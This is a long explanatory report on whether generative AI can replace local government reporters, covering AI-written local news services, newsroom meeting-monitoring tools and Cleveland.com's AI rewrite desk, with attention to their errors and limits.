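# Can Generative AI Replace Local Beat Reporting?

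## What a local government reporter does

A local government reporter covers the public bodies that run one place, such as its city council, school board and planning commission. Journalists call this a beat, meaning a subject or institution that one reporter covers continuously. Much of a beat's value comes from that continuity, since a reporter who sat through last year's budget talks will notice when this year's figures don't follow from them. In the United States, newspapers, many of them small weeklies, have traditionally done most of this work, and the number of people doing it has shrunk for two decades.

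Generative AI, software that produces text, speech or images on request, reached newsrooms in the middle of that decline. The most important kind for reporting is the language model, which is trained on text and can write, summarise and answer questions. Sophie Culpepper had spent two years as the full-time reporter at LexObserver, a news site in Lexington, Massachusetts. In 2023 she interviewed a publisher who was developing a model to cover public meetings. Afterwards she was convinced that the technology would be able to do this work, but undecided about whether it should.

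### One decision, from agenda to story

Zoning rules set what an owner may build on a piece of land, and a rezoning changes those rules for one site. Councils vote on rezoning requests regularly, and a few of these requests change a town for decades. In 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, considered a plan to annex a site (bring it inside the city limits) and then rezone it for a development code-named Project Blue. The Arizona Daily Star described the project as up to ten data centers on 290 acres near the county fairgrounds.

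A reporter often first sees a decision like this as a line on an agenda, the list of business that a public body publishes before it meets. In Arizona, the mayor and city manager generally set the council's agenda, council members can ask to add to it, and other items come up through boards such as the planning commission, according to a guide in The Copper Courier. A staff report usually accompanies each item. For a rezoning, a city or county planner summarises the request, evaluates it against the local plans and ordinances, and often recommends that the council approve it, deny it, attach conditions or postpone it (American Planning Association, 2017). The agenda and these attachments make up the packet, which reporters seldom have long to read. In California, agendas usually come out 72 hours before the meeting, according to the Institute for Local Government.

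A reporter who reads agenda packets skeptically can find news behind routine wording. In Lexington, an item about additional funding requests under a federal relief act turned out to be about serious problems with the police radio system. Other items are on a consent calendar, which the City of Piedmont's *How to understand a City Council agenda* defines as a list of routine items that pass with a single vote. A council can approve contracts this way without discussing them.

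The reporter then talks to people. Reynolds Center's *A business reporter's guide to zoning* (2019) advises reporters not to rely entirely on the internet, to get to know the business owners and community advocates who may have seen developers looking over a site, and to check their facts with a planner. In Tucson, the local news site Arizona Luminaria found that some elected officials didn't know which company was behind Project Blue. One of them, a county supervisor named Heinz, objected to the idea that he could be bound by a non-disclosure agreement he had never signed or heard of. The site also had county documents indicating that the mayor, Regina Romero, knew about the project as early as March 2023. Romero confirmed this in an interview, Arizona Luminaria (2025) reported, but said she had not known that the project was a data center or that Amazon would run it. Only Romero could say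 what she had understood at the time, and readers have to decide whether to believe her.

Council meetings are long. For *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026) collected recordings of 54 regular council meetings in Ann Arbor, Michigan, which totaled 125 hours, or about two hours and twenty minutes each. Culpepper wrote that a reporter sometimes has to sit through two boring hours for the ten minutes that matter. She also went for the looks between members and the people she ran into. She was certain that attending brought her tips she would not otherwise have received, but less certain that it raised her standing in the town.

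A reporter who visits the site can learn what a planner's map leaves out, such as how close the nearest bedroom windows are, or whether the people who live there have heard of the plan. The reporter also needs to check the numbers. When a data center proposal came back to the council in San Marcos, Texas, the San Marcos Daily Record's *Data Center proposal returns to council* reported from city documents that the landowner wanted the city to annex 64 acres but rezone 200. A reporter could easily use one figure for both requests by mistake. The paper also knew that the council had turned down an earlier version, which a beat reporter would remember but a newcomer would have to find out.

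The reporter writes the story last, and for a routine meeting the form is simple. A teaching guide from Revolutions in Communication tells students to open with what the council voted to do, then place two or three direct quotations from council members, staff or public comment near the top of the story.

The Tucson city council voted against the developer and stopped the annexation. Tucson Spotlight's *Secrecy around Project Blue prompts calls for NDA limits* noted that within weeks of the vote, the developer and the local electric utility were moving ahead with the project outside the city. A reporter who followed only the council's agenda could have thought the matter was closed.

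### What the law opens to a reporter

Each American state has its own open meetings and public records laws, and the details differ. Open meetings laws require public bodies to deliberate and vote in public, with listed exceptions. Public records are the documents, recordings and data that a public body publishes or must release on request. Many councils partly meet these duties by posting video of their meetings online, as Yan and colleagues note. The video may appear soon after the meeting. The City of Tucson's *Data Centers* (2025) gives 48 hours as typical for its planning commission. Minutes, the official written account, tend to come later because the body has to approve them first. They usually list motions and votes and leave out most of the argument.

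Exceptions in the law allow a public body to hold part of a meeting in closed session, where it may exclude the public. Piedmont, a small city in California, lists personnel, legal matters and property negotiations as typical subjects. If its council takes a reportable action in closed session, the mayor announces it at the start of the next regular meeting, so residents learn the outcome without hearing how the members reached it.

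An official who holds a public record must release it unless an exemption applies, but American law imposes no general duty to answer a reporter's questions. The official can decline to explain the record, ignore the reporter's calls or pass every question to a lawyer.

In 2023 Pima County, which surrounds Tucson, signed an NDA for Project Blue that committed it to keep Amazon Web Services' role secret for five years or until the project was complete, whichever came first. The agreement barred the county from disclosing confidential information without Amazon's consent, the Arizona Daily Star reported, but allowed it to comply with a public records request if it gave Amazon ten days' notice to seek a court order blocking the release. Arizona Luminaria (2025) obtained the agreement through such a request. The agreement named Amazon, whose involvement county officials had still not publicly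 confirmed. Officials had already said that an NDA existed, which helped because a requester has to know roughly what to ask for.

This kind of secrecy is common for data centers. Sociologist Eric Bonds and a research partner found NDAs in at least 25 of the 31 Virginia projects they surveyed, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). Tucson's city attorney said that unelected staff there sign them as standard practice, while the mayor and council do not. In Louisiana, elected officials have begun to sign them too, according to Type Investigations (2026). Most rezonings are smaller and involve no NDA, so the data center cases are weak evidence of how often a reporter on an ordinary beat encounters one.

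### What each task needs

Some steps in reporting a story like this one require a public record, some require another person who is willing to talk, and some require someone to be physically present.

| Task | What it needs | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the agenda packet | A public record | Dull labels can cover important items |
| Following the meeting | A public record if there is a full recording; otherwise a body in the room | Cameras miss the hallway and much of the audience |
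| Requesting unpublished documents | A public record | The requester has to know what to ask for |
| Talking to people before and after the meeting | Willingness to talk | Many of these conversations begin by chance, in person |
| Asking the official who proposed the item | Willingness to talk | The official may refuse, or may not know |
| Looking at the site | A body in a place | Maps and photographs do part of the job |
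| Checking the numbers | A public record, and often willingness to talk | Some figures make no sense until a planner explains them |
| Writing the story | None of the three | The story depends on what the other tasks turned up |

The sorting is rough. Covering meetings is one of the largest tasks on the list, and it shifts from in-person work to work from records when a town starts recording them. Culpepper attended many of her meetings remotely during the pandemic. The tasks also depend on one another. A remark in a hallway can lead to a records request, and the document that comes back can lead to a question for the mayor. A newsroom that drops one task can therefore lose more than that task alone.

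Sorting a reporter's tasks into those that need only a public record and those that need someone willing to talk does not settle which ones software can do. Software can attempt the first kind but may misread the record, and for the second it can at least call the person.

### How many reporters are left

Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism counts American news outlets every year. According to its 2026 figures, 170 newspapers closed between July 2025 and August 2026, nearly three a week (Local News Initiative, *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss*, 2026). About 5,400 remain, 40% fewer than in 2004. Only about 300 new outlets have opened in five years, most of them digital.

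A news desert is a place with little or no local news reporting. Medill applies the term only to counties with no source of professional, locally based news. There are now 238 of these, up 26 in a year, according to Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). This definition leaves out counties that have a newspaper, even though such a county can still have no reporter at its board meetings. The Southern Illinoisan, a regional daily, has three news reporters for a territory that the Local News Initiative compares to Massachusetts and New Jersey combined.

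Muck Rack, a company that keeps a database of journalists, and Rebuild Local News, a coalition that campaigns for public support of the press, estimate the number of "local journalist equivalents", adjusting for part-timers and for people who write for several outlets. Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* puts the national average at 7.8 per 100,000 residents, against roughly 40 in 2002. At that rate, a city of 50,000 has about four journalists to cover everything, including sport and crime. The figure for 2025 was 8.2, but the method has changed since, so the apparent drop over the last year means little. The fall since 2002 is far too large for the change of method to explain.

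The same index found no education story naming a local community in 77% of counties in the first three months of 2026. That figure warrants more caution because the sorting was partly automated and only about 182,000 of the 4.2 million articles in the sample carried a confirmed local signal, so the index probably missed some school coverage.

Total newspaper employment, including printers and advertising staff, fell from about 365,000 in 2005 to about 92,000, according to Medill's 2025 figures in Fortune (2025). Yan and colleagues point out that reporting on city councils was never exhaustive, even at the old staffing levels, and favoured conflict over routine business. A fair test of software therefore shouldn't assume that reporters used to attend every meeting.

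### Three meanings of "replace"

People who argue about whether AI can replace these reporters often mean different things by "replace." In one sense, software replaces a reporter when it does the same task, such as finding the rezoning that matters in the packet or questioning the mayor and getting an answer.

In another sense, generative AI replaces the reporter when it produces a similar article, which is a much lower standard. A meeting story written the way it is taught in class, with the vote at the top and a few quotations from the people who spoke, requires only the packet and a recording. Software could write one without contacting anyone, and a reader comparing the two articles might see no difference. But a story about Project Blue written that way would have lacked the mayor's account of what she knew.

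In the remaining sense, an employer or a town stops paying for a reporter, which can happen without any software taking over the work. After the McClatchy newspaper chain cut staff in September 2026, the journalists' union said that Tacoma, Washington, would no longer have a journalist dedicated to covering city hall (Noveck, 2026, *For the US news industry, a tough summer draws to a close*). An internal memo quoted in the article gave weak subscriber interest as the reason.

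The reverse can also happen, with software taking over a task while the reporter keeps her job. Culpepper thought that with fewer meetings to attend, she might have finished some of the longer stories she left as notes. An AI outlet is a news site on which software selects and writes most of the items. If one opens in a town that has had no reporter for years, it may produce the articles a reporter would have written, but nobody there loses a job to it.

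## The view that software can cover towns that have no reporter

The case for AI outlets is strongest in towns that have had no reporter for years. Supporters argue that an automated account of a council meeting there should be compared with no account at all. Residents who would otherwise have heard nothing may put up with misspelled names and flat writing, even though these look bad beside a good beat reporter's work.

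This "better than nothing" argument also applies outside news deserts, in places that have a newspaper but no reporter at most of their public meetings. In Maine, the number of journalists fell from 2,600 to just over 700 in twenty-five years, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Rise of AI Local News* (2025). Mark Stodder, who chairs the board of the Maine Trust for Local News, a network of independent outlets, told the magazine that the state holds hundreds if not thousands of public meetings and that no one could attend or even watch them all. Ulrike Langer, who writes a newsletter on media innovation, describes a similar shortage in Contra Costa County, California. The county has more than a million people in 20 cities, and the East Bay Times has one civic reporter to cover their 450 elected officials.

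The argument can appeal even to a cautious newsroom. WFIU/WTIU, a public broadcaster in Indiana, doesn't let its reporters have a language model write up their facts. But according to its AI policy, it is considering using AI to capture what people say at public meetings in communities with no other news outlet.

An early version of the idea appeared at Duke University, where a publication covering Durham, North Carolina, used a chatbot to turn press releases from the city and other local bodies into news stories. In Duke Today's *A.I. Puts Eyes on Durham News* (2024), its organiser described the aim as filling a gap in coverage and said, "We're not replacing student journalism at all." But a press release contains only what the city has decided to announce. Newer services start from recordings of meetings, which also contain the arguments and dissenting votes.

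Supporters also point to cost. A reporter can sit through one meeting at a time, while software can process hundreds of recordings at once. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that Citizen Portal, a site that turns government meetings into short articles, draws on about 18,000 municipalities and produces up to 24,000 articles a day, or a little over one per municipality. No newspaper company could staff the same coverage nationally.

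The last part of the case is that readers can check the work. "Every article links to its source material," Alaska News says on its front page. Civic Sunlight, a newsletter service in Maine, links each summary to the moment in the video when the discussion took place. A reader who doubts a figure can check it without having to trust the outlet, which isn't possible with most newspaper interviews. The links are less useful for finding out what the software left out, because the reader would have to watch the meeting to do that.

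### Alaska News and Walter

Lee and Lucas Brown are twin brothers who founded the technology company Tune and later left Seattle's startup scene for Alaska. *Twin tech founders who left Seattle for Alaska* (Schlosser, 2026) reports that they now want to replace the traditional newsroom with artificial intelligence. Their outlet, Alaska News, gives a milder purpose on its About page, which Media Bias Fact Check's *Alaska News* summarises as expanding coverage of public meetings, government records and communities that traditional news organisations cover less. The Browns developed the original technology, and a team of five now operates the platform.

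The software transcribes public meetings and monitors official records, including campaign finance filings and public safety reports such as Alaska State Troopers dispatches. It picks out possible stories and drafts the articles. Most carry the byline "Walter," after the television anchor Walter Cronkite. Walter is an AI agent, meaning a language model that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as search or publishing software. It has published thousands of articles since its launch earlier in 2026, and the site runs about 20 local items a day, according to Marketplace's *Behind the screens* (2026). By September 21, readers could load more than 4,700 older articles from the front page.

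Every draft goes through an automated review. Alaska News then holds some stories for a person to check before publication and publishes others without that check. The outlet says its editors edit or review nearly every article, but mostly after publication. An article names its reviewer only when that person has completed a full review, so readers can tell whether anyone has. The editors also add context, make corrections, contact sources and do some further reporting. If they come from the same five-person team that runs the software, they can't have much time for each of the day's 20 items.

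The Alaska News front page for September 21 shows what this approach produces. One article reported that Juneau was moving ahead with a $27 million federal buyout of 16 flood-prone homes, and that its Assembly had not decided whether the homeowners or the city would pay the 25% local share. The owners of those homes would want to know that, and unresolved details like this tend to go unnoticed in staff reports. The top story was a drug arrest after a traffic stop. Another item reported that a federal agency had awarded $110,693 to an Anchorage company's subsidiary for a medical coder in Kansas, and the events calendar included a university's visit to a high school in New Mexico. An editor in Anchorage would probably have dropped those last two items. Software that monitors every record will find many items like these, and deciding what to leave out remains a large part of the job.

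Media Bias Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, gives Alaska News a "High" grade for factual reporting. It praises an article about a murder charge in the village of Emmonak. The article stated that its whole account came from a troopers' dispatch and that the available record contained no response from the defendant or his attorney. That disclosure is honest and useful, but a reporter would have phoned the attorney.

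Media Bias Fact Check found no failed fact checks for the outlet, but withheld its top grade because the outlet publishes some articles before anyone has read them and doesn't yet have a long record. The lack of failed checks is weak evidence about its accuracy, because Media Bias Fact Check rates the outlet's traffic as "minimal" and fact-checking organisations seldom examine stories about small-town traffic stops.

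Grove (2026), in *This Alaska journalist interviewed an AI 'news reporter'*, reported for Alaska Public Media that Nathaniel Herz, executive editor of the Anchorage Press, interviewed Walter through a chat window. The interview shows that Walter can answer a journalist's questions in text, but it is weak evidence about how Alaska News works, because a language model's description of its own methods is also generated text and may not match what the software does. The people who built the system and wrote its policies are better sources on that.

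Readers fund Alaska News, which takes no advertising and says it has no outside investors. Its articles are free. Half of each subscription becomes credits that the subscriber assigns to the authors they read, and the other half pays for the platform.

### Citizen Portal and Daily News

Paul Allen, who cofounded the genealogy company Ancestry.com, started Citizen Portal in 2023. It collects government documents and transcripts of municipal meetings, and its software picks out anything notable and writes short summaries. In October 2026 Allen launched a second company, Daily News, which lets people start a publication about their own town and fill it with articles generated from Citizen Portal's data. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating Local News*, Allen said he wanted to "replace the loss of the newspapers with some new mechanism" that could inform the public.

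By early December, Daily News had 45 publications. Thirty-four had a human editor, though some of those editors worked for Allen's own companies. The other eleven carried the label "this paper has no local editor yet" and published Citizen Portal material automatically. Another 210 people had applied to edit a paper for their hometown, and Allen expected to cover thousands of communities within months.

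The software writes the articles, runs the marketing, solicits advertising from local businesses and makes clips for social media. After publication, it gives each article an internal score for newsworthiness, sources cited and political leaning. Allen presents the score as a safeguard against editors' mistakes and biases. But readers may see a mistake before the software scores the article, and the score itself comes from an AI system.

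Editors at Daily News can choose and rework stories or leave nearly everything to the software, and they set how many articles people can read before they have to pay. The Daily News team selects the editors, only some of whom have a background in journalism, so "has a human editor" can mean very different amounts of oversight and experience. Daily News allows much of the range that *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) describes across roughly 30 such outlets worldwide, from those where an editor reviews every story to Italy's Redazione Zero, whose publisher approves none in advance.

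Omar Billawala, a part-time contracts attorney in San Jose, runs three of the papers, for San Jose, San Francisco and Oakland. He spends four to six hours a day exchanging text or audio with the Daily News agents to edit and publish articles. A recent front page in San Jose had stories about the weather, a pet up for adoption and a hometown soccer player. Billawala told Columbia Journalism Review that the work had shown him how hard it is to be completely objective "at a distance." The bylines name a desk, such as the business desk, instead of a writer. Some sites give all or part of an editor's name at the bottom, and others give none.

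Daily News works as a franchise. The editor pays the company at least $299 a month, depending on the town's population. Once subscriptions have covered that fee, the editor and the company split any further revenue equally. Suppose an edition on the cheapest plan brings in $1,000 a month. The first $299 covers the fee, and each side takes half of the remaining $701, which leaves the editor with about $350. To earn $1,000 a month, the editor would need to bring in $2,299, or about 230 subscribers paying $10 each.

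Three hundred dollars a month is far less than a reporter's salary, but much of the saving comes from moving the risk to the editor, who pays whether or not anyone subscribes. Allen said people were signing up to run papers in towns with a few hundred residents. At $10 a reader, an editor there might need most of the adults in town to subscribe before making $1,000 a month. Retired people or enthusiasts may do the work for little or nothing, as volunteers have long done for small-town newsletters. Otherwise, the smallest towns, which the "better than nothing" argument is mostly about, seem the most likely to end up with an automated edition.

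### Civic Sunlight and Coastie

Some services are meant to do less than a newspaper. Tom Cochran and David Mortlock, two friends who had moved to a small town in Maine, started Civic Sunlight in 2024 because they couldn't keep up with their town council. The meetings were all online, but there were too many hours to watch. "I just don't have time, because I have three kids," Cochran told Columbia Journalism Review. Their software goes through the recordings and sends subscribers a free email newsletter, written entirely by the software, that briefly summarizes the most notable topics. By May 2025 the newsletters covered some twenty towns, and more than a thousand people had signed up.

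In November 2024, Civic Sunlight's newsletter for Concord, New Hampshire, reported that the city council had approved funding for a sports field and a library activity center. The council had only discussed the field, and it had funded the activity center years before. A resident who believed the newsletter would have been worse off than one who had read nothing, since someone who opposed the spending might have concluded that it was too late to object. Such errors are the main weakness in the argument that AI coverage is better than none. The comparison favours the software when its mistakes are small, like the misheard name of a local lake in another Civic Sunlight newsletter.

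The Concord error came to light because the city's newspaper, the Concord Monitor, pointed it out. In a town without a newspaper, a correction would depend on an official or resident who had been at the meeting and also read the newsletter. Citizen Portal relies partly on this kind of correction. Its general manager, Thomas Dyches, told the San Mateo Daily Journal that verification is a challenge at its volume and that readers can report mistakes.

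Cochran and Mortlock responded by forming a partnership with the Midcoast Villager, a Maine paper made from four older outlets. Its reporters can search the summaries and follow up on what they find. Alex Seitz-Wald, an editor there, said the paper didn't have the staff to cover all those towns, "never have and never will." His remark supports the founders' view that there was little coverage to begin with. The founders' decision to add human review suggests that they no longer considered a fully automated newsletter good enough.

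Locunity began in Martinez, California, after the town's newspaper closed in 2021. Its chief executive, Jonathan Bash, lives there. The company covers about 100 jurisdictions in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Bash sees a potential market of around 90,000 local government bodies across the country. Before a meeting, Locunity gives its software a list of expected speakers and some background on the agency. The software then uses the video to write a briefing on what mattered, what each side argued, how the votes went and what happens next. A human editor checks the names, quotations and numbers.

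Coastside News Group, which publishes the Half Moon Bay Review and the Pacifica Tribune south of San Francisco, runs these reports in a section called "Coastie" and labels them as AI-generated. Richard Klein, the chief executive, told Langer that the publisher's own checking mostly consists of making sure proper names are spelled correctly and taking corrections from readers who were at the meetings. He considers the stiff style an advantage because it helps readers tell the AI reports from the paper's own stories. Klein and another Coastside director have invested in Locunity, as the publisher discloses, so his assessment isn't independent.

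Klein is nonetheless modest about the product. "In a way, it's really more information than news," he told the San Mateo Daily Journal. A Coastie report can tell a resident that the water board voted to raise rates and what the members said about it. It won't include an answer from the manager who proposed the increase unless the manager gave one during the meeting. Few people object to a searchable summary of a public meeting, so there would be less to argue about if everyone described these services as Klein does. Allen talks about replacing lost newspapers, which is a much bigger claim for material that software makes from similar recordings.

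But calling it information doesn't make it neutral. Bash acknowledged to Langer that choosing what to summarise, and how much space to give it, involves editorial judgment. Locunity sells to labor unions and to the companies they negotiate with, and he argues that a business serving both sides has no financial reason to favour one. That is a fair answer to the charge of deliberate slant, but it is less reassuring about subjects that none of the paying customers care about.

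### Towns that already have a newspaper

Many of these services operate in places that still have reporters. San Jose, San Francisco and Oakland have newspapers. Anchorage, where Alaska News has its office, has the Anchorage Press, which announced a monthly print edition of 12,000 copies starting in September 2026. Large publishers are also interested in such places. Columbia Journalism Review reported that USA Today Co., the country's largest newspaper publisher, uses AI to create content for several of its sites in the Boston suburbs, and that Patch, a network of local news sites, is developing a tool to summarise meetings.

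New AI sites can take readers, subscribers and advertisers from existing newsrooms, and some also use those newsrooms' work. *Michigan's newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others' reporting* (Howard, 2026) found that Prism News rewrites other outlets' local reporting. In Virginia, a company called Nota opened sites for Henrico and Chesterfield counties, where a local outlet, the Citizen, already publishes. Nota's policy was to use only primary sources such as public records. Axios' *AI-powered news sites launch in Henrico and Chesterfield* (2026) reports that the Citizen's Tom Lappas accused Nota of using his staff's photographs without permission. Nota's Josh Brandau replied that the company had taken the work down at once and admitted that staff had not been following the policy.

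The founders generally reply that a town can have a newspaper and still have no one covering its meetings. "Journalists can't get to everything," said Dyches of Citizen Portal, who hopes that local reporters will use the site as a source and check for themselves what officials said. Klein and Bash also say they don't intend to replace reporters. In their view, the gap is in meetings that no reporter attends, and a city with a daily paper can have hundreds of those a year. The staffing figures from Maine and Contra Costa County support them on this point.

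The reply is less convincing about money. A site that covers only meetings the local paper ignores can still compete with it for subscribers, and the Daily News software also solicits advertising from local businesses. The sites also cover more than neglected meetings. They have run stories about the weather, a pet adoption and a soccer player, all staples of an ordinary local paper, and San Jose already had plenty of weather forecasts. A useful test would be to measure what share of a site's articles concern public meetings that no other outlet covered. A high share would support the founders' argument even in a large city.

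The towns that most need coverage are also hard to build a business on. Locunity lets publishers in its service area use its platform free, and its paying customers are mostly advocacy groups because small newsrooms have so little money. Cochran told Columbia Journalism Review that a service like Civic Sunlight does the most good in small towns and news deserts, but that a company starting there has the hardest time growing. At the time, he and Mortlock were planning pilot programs in larger cities in Ohio, Massachusetts and Texas.

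## The view that AI should monitor and write while reporters report

Newspapers that still have reporters can use the same software to free up their reporters' time. Reporters spend much of their week sitting through meetings and typing up stories. Supporters of this view argue that if software did that work, reporters could spend the time with people and in places that software can't reach. This wouldn't help a town with no reporter, but it could help the remaining reporters cover more.

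The argument holds only if a newsroom can let AI write stories and monitor meetings without making the reporting worse. The newsroom also has to use the saved time for reporting, rather than to publish more stories or employ fewer people.

### The Cleveland rewrite desk

Cleveland's Plain Dealer, which publishes online as Cleveland.com, is the best-known case. Its newsroom shrank from about 400 employees in the late 1990s to 71 by early 2026, according to The Washington Post's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human* (2026). Over three years its editor, Chris Quinn, brought in AI tools that transcribe local government meetings, search town websites for leads and help with drafts. Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) reported that an early set left the newsroom with more stories than expected, so reporters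 spent more time typing than ever.

Quinn's solution was a modern version of the rewrite desk, where newspaper staff once took calls from reporters in the field and turned their notes into prose. In January 2026 he hired Joshua Newman as an "AI rewrite specialist." A reporter sends typed notes and quotations to Newman, who prompts an in-house version of ChatGPT to draft the article. Newman checks the draft and returns it to the reporter for a final review. Most of these articles are short, simple stories from Lorain, Lake and Geauga counties, and some are rewritten press releases. Slashdot's *Ohio Newspaper Removes Writing From Reporters' Jobs* lists Medina County as the latest county added.

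Quinn told readers in a February 14 letter that the arrangement had "effectively freed up an extra workday" each week for these reporters. Leila Atassi, who oversees the desk, told Columbia Journalism Review that the reporters were producing as many stories per week as before and had gained a day for reporting in the field. Both were describing a desk they run, about a month after it started.

Atassi's example was Hannah Drown, who covers Lorain County, where she grew up. The State of Ohio had been quietly assembling farmland there to attract large-scale industry. Residents told Drown at their kitchen tables what the land meant to their families, which Atassi said doesn't happen when reporters are "chained to production." No recording of a public meeting would have contained those conversations. The example is weaker evidence that the rewrite desk made the conversations possible, since reporters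 visited farmers before chatbots existed.

Atassi acknowledged that the chatbot sometimes makes things up and that it most often gets quotations wrong, but said that no such error had reached publication. Newman can catch altered quotations by comparing the draft with the notes. But he wasn't at the interview, so if the notes are wrong or leave out important context, only the reporter is likely to notice, which makes the reporter's final review important.

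### Staff accounts and later results

Quinn told The Washington Post that he now expects reporters covering these counties to file four stories a day with the help of AI. In an eight-hour day, that leaves two hours to find each story, make calls, type notes and check the draft. Quinn also wants these reporters to invite mayors and police chiefs to coffee, and one meeting could take half that time. A rewritten press release may take only minutes, so the quota isn't impossible. If the reporters were already filing about that many stories, Atassi's claim of steady output could also be true. But Quinn told the Post that the desk was restoring local coverage the paper lost when it closed most of its outlying bureaus, which suggests that output has risen.

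Four current and former staff members told the Post, on condition of anonymity, that the growing reliance on AI had hurt quality and morale. One said that the AI-generated stories had minimal guardrails. Quinn replied that a reporter and an editor review every story the AI drafts. Another of the four had tried to use the tools but still received a performance review indicating that they used AI too little. Four accounts are too few to show how common these complaints are in a newsroom of 71. Drown's praise of the desk as a "teammate" also calls for some caution, because she was speaking on the record about a project her editor had championed.

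In September, Cleveland.com published an AI-generated article about the resignation of Cuyahoga County's law director under the byline of Kaitlin Durbin, a government reporter who was on her honeymoon. Durbin wrote on X that she "did not write or review a word of it" (Dupré, 2026, *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper of Slapping Her Name on an AI*). The site removed her name and added a correction. *The Cleveland Plain Dealer’s AI department co-opted a staffer’s byline* (Dynamics of Writing, 2026) quotes a reply in which Quinn called the byline "a simple mistake" resulting from a miscommunication between editors.

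The editors learned of the mistake from Durbin's post, after publication, and readers would have assumed that she had reported the story. Durbin didn't say that the article contained factual errors, and one misplaced byline doesn't show that the checks routinely fail. But the paper's byline rules make this kind of confusion more likely. The "Advance Local Express Desk" shares a byline only when the reporter did minimal work, such as forwarding a press release, according to Columbia Journalism Review. On other AI-drafted stories, the reporter's name appears alone. Quinn compared the chatbot to Microsoft Excel, which newspapers don't credit either.

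### Tools that alert a reporter and publish nothing

Many newsrooms use AI to monitor meetings but leave the writing to people. Mistakes in monitoring do less harm, because a reporter should catch them before the public sees them. Tom Cochran of Civic Sunlight told Columbia Journalism Review that his company's model is typically 90 to 95 percent accurate. An error rate of 5 to 10 percent is a serious problem in a newsletter that goes straight to residents, but a reporter looking for leads can tolerate it.

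Hearst, which owns the San Francisco Chronicle and the Houston Chronicle, built a tool called Assembly for its newspapers. More than 200 programs check government websites every hour for new meeting recordings. Assembly transcribes each recording into a spreadsheet with links to the matching moments, and emails reporters when a keyword they have chosen comes up. Reporters can also ask a language model to summarise a transcript or answer questions about it. Assembly transcribed 13,119 hours of meetings between May 2024 and April 2025, according to O'Rourke, in *Hearst’s new tool harnesses AI to expand local news coverage*. One person listening for 40 hours a week would need more than six years to hear them all.

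Hearst trains its reporters to check the recording, then make calls and talk to sources, before they publish anything from a summary. The San Francisco Chronicle's Online Journalism Awards entry, *San Francisco Chronicle*, credits the tool with dozens of stories that the paper might have missed or found much later. One was about hospital delays that kept patients waiting in ambulances and cost taxpayers thousands of dollars.

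Keyword alerts depend on the reporter guessing the right word. An alert for "Amazon" would have found nothing in a Tucson meeting where everyone said "Project Blue." The Philadelphia Inquirer's Scribe tool instead sorts and summarises the developments in each transcript, then scores and ranks them by a newsworthiness framework that the paper's reporters and editors wrote, according to OpenAI's *How news organizations are using AI to advance their vital missions* (2026). A reporter can then start with the highest-ranked items without knowing in advance what to look for.

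Teaching software what counts as news takes a lot of editing time. The Inquirer's most visible example is Scrape, a related tool that searches small local sources for newsletter items, which an editor had been spending about 12 hours a week finding by hand. Lenfest Institute's *How The Philadelphia Inquirer built Scrape, an AI tool* (2026) describes how the team compared Scrape's daily list with the editor's own for three or four months, while the editor marked what was useful. Early lists were full of rescheduled meetings and routine road closures.

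The Inquirer's newsletters cover suburbs that it had largely neglected for years, and they have more than 50,000 free subscriptions. The Currency's *Can AI save local news* reports that scans of community meetings in those suburbs turned up a zoning issue related to an immigration detention facility and a proposal for a data center. A tool that reads transcripts can still miss an item that members hardly discuss, such as a contract passed on a consent calendar, which may appear in the transcript only as a number.

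Two Connecticut newsrooms have built their own tools. One of them, the broadcaster Connecticut Public, has a Public Meeting Monitor that picks out up to three potentially newsworthy items from each meeting and posts them to an internal chat channel. One alert concerned a seemingly routine finance board discussion that mentioned unusual spending. Another came from a Hartford council meeting where residents complained about a prominent nonprofit. In both cases, the newsroom did more reporting before publishing a story. Two of its highest-engagement stories of the year began as tips from the monitor, according to Local Media Association's *How Connecticut Public used AI to uncover more local stories* (2026).

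At the Connecticut Mirror, a nonprofit news site with a staff of 25, data reporter Angela Eichhorst built Legitalk, which transcribes state legislative committee hearings and marks each point where someone mentions a bill. Langer reported that a housing reporter used it to read an eight-hour hearing in two hours but still had to interview people and write the story. Eichhorst planned to extend the approach to Connecticut's 169 municipalities, which is harder because town meetings have no bill numbers to index by.

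By September 2026 the Mirror was using transcripts of town meetings in published stories. One story reported that more than half a dozen towns had hired the company BusPatrol to put cameras on school buses and record drivers who illegally pass the buses. A note at the end credited AI transcription of municipal meetings on YouTube but didn't list which facts came from the transcripts. Transcripts are an obvious way to notice that several towns are signing with the same company.

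The rest of the article shows how much reporting can follow from such a lead. Insurance Journal's *Connecticut Towns Installing License Plate Reading Cameras on School Buses* (2026), a reprint, includes the company's account of how long it keeps the video and the objections of a teacher who fears that immigration agencies will get it. Vernon's police chief said his town had installed the cameras to avoid future tragedies. The state transportation department reported 12 deaths and 23 serious injuries involving school buses in six years. The article noted it was unclear how many involved a car passing a stopped bus, which matters a great deal for the chief's argument. The governor had also called for a pause on new license plate readers, and the article pointed out that his guidance didn't specifically mention bus cameras.

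Most of the evidence for these tools comes from people with a stake in them. O'Rourke works for Hearst, OpenAI supplies the technology behind Scribe, and the Lenfest Institute owns the Inquirer. They describe successful alerts but don't say how many alerts led nowhere or how many stories the software missed. Still, the successful alerts led to real stories at several newsrooms that built their tools separately.

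Cost is also a limit. Eichhorst's job depended on a grant, and Langer points out that most small newsrooms have no technical staff to build and adjust such a system. But Jim Haddadin, Connecticut Public's investigative editor, said the tools had improved so much since 2025 that a newsroom following a single council may now have options of its own.

### Whether writing is part of reporting

Many journalists reject the idea that writing is a chore to hand over. In Convulsions' *AI Didn't Write This*, a journalist who started in 1985 says AI has robbed reporters of at least half the job. Part of that complaint is about enjoyment and craft, which matter to journalists but don't show that readers lose anything.

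The more practical objection is that reporters often discover what they don't know by trying to write it down. Drown once sent the desk her notes on the possible repossession of 41 county sheriff's cruisers, and the chatbot helped turn them into a 600-word article. A reporter writing that story has to explain who could take the cars and why. If she can't, she knows she has another call to make. A chatbot working from incomplete notes may produce an article that reads so smoothly that nobody notices what's missing.

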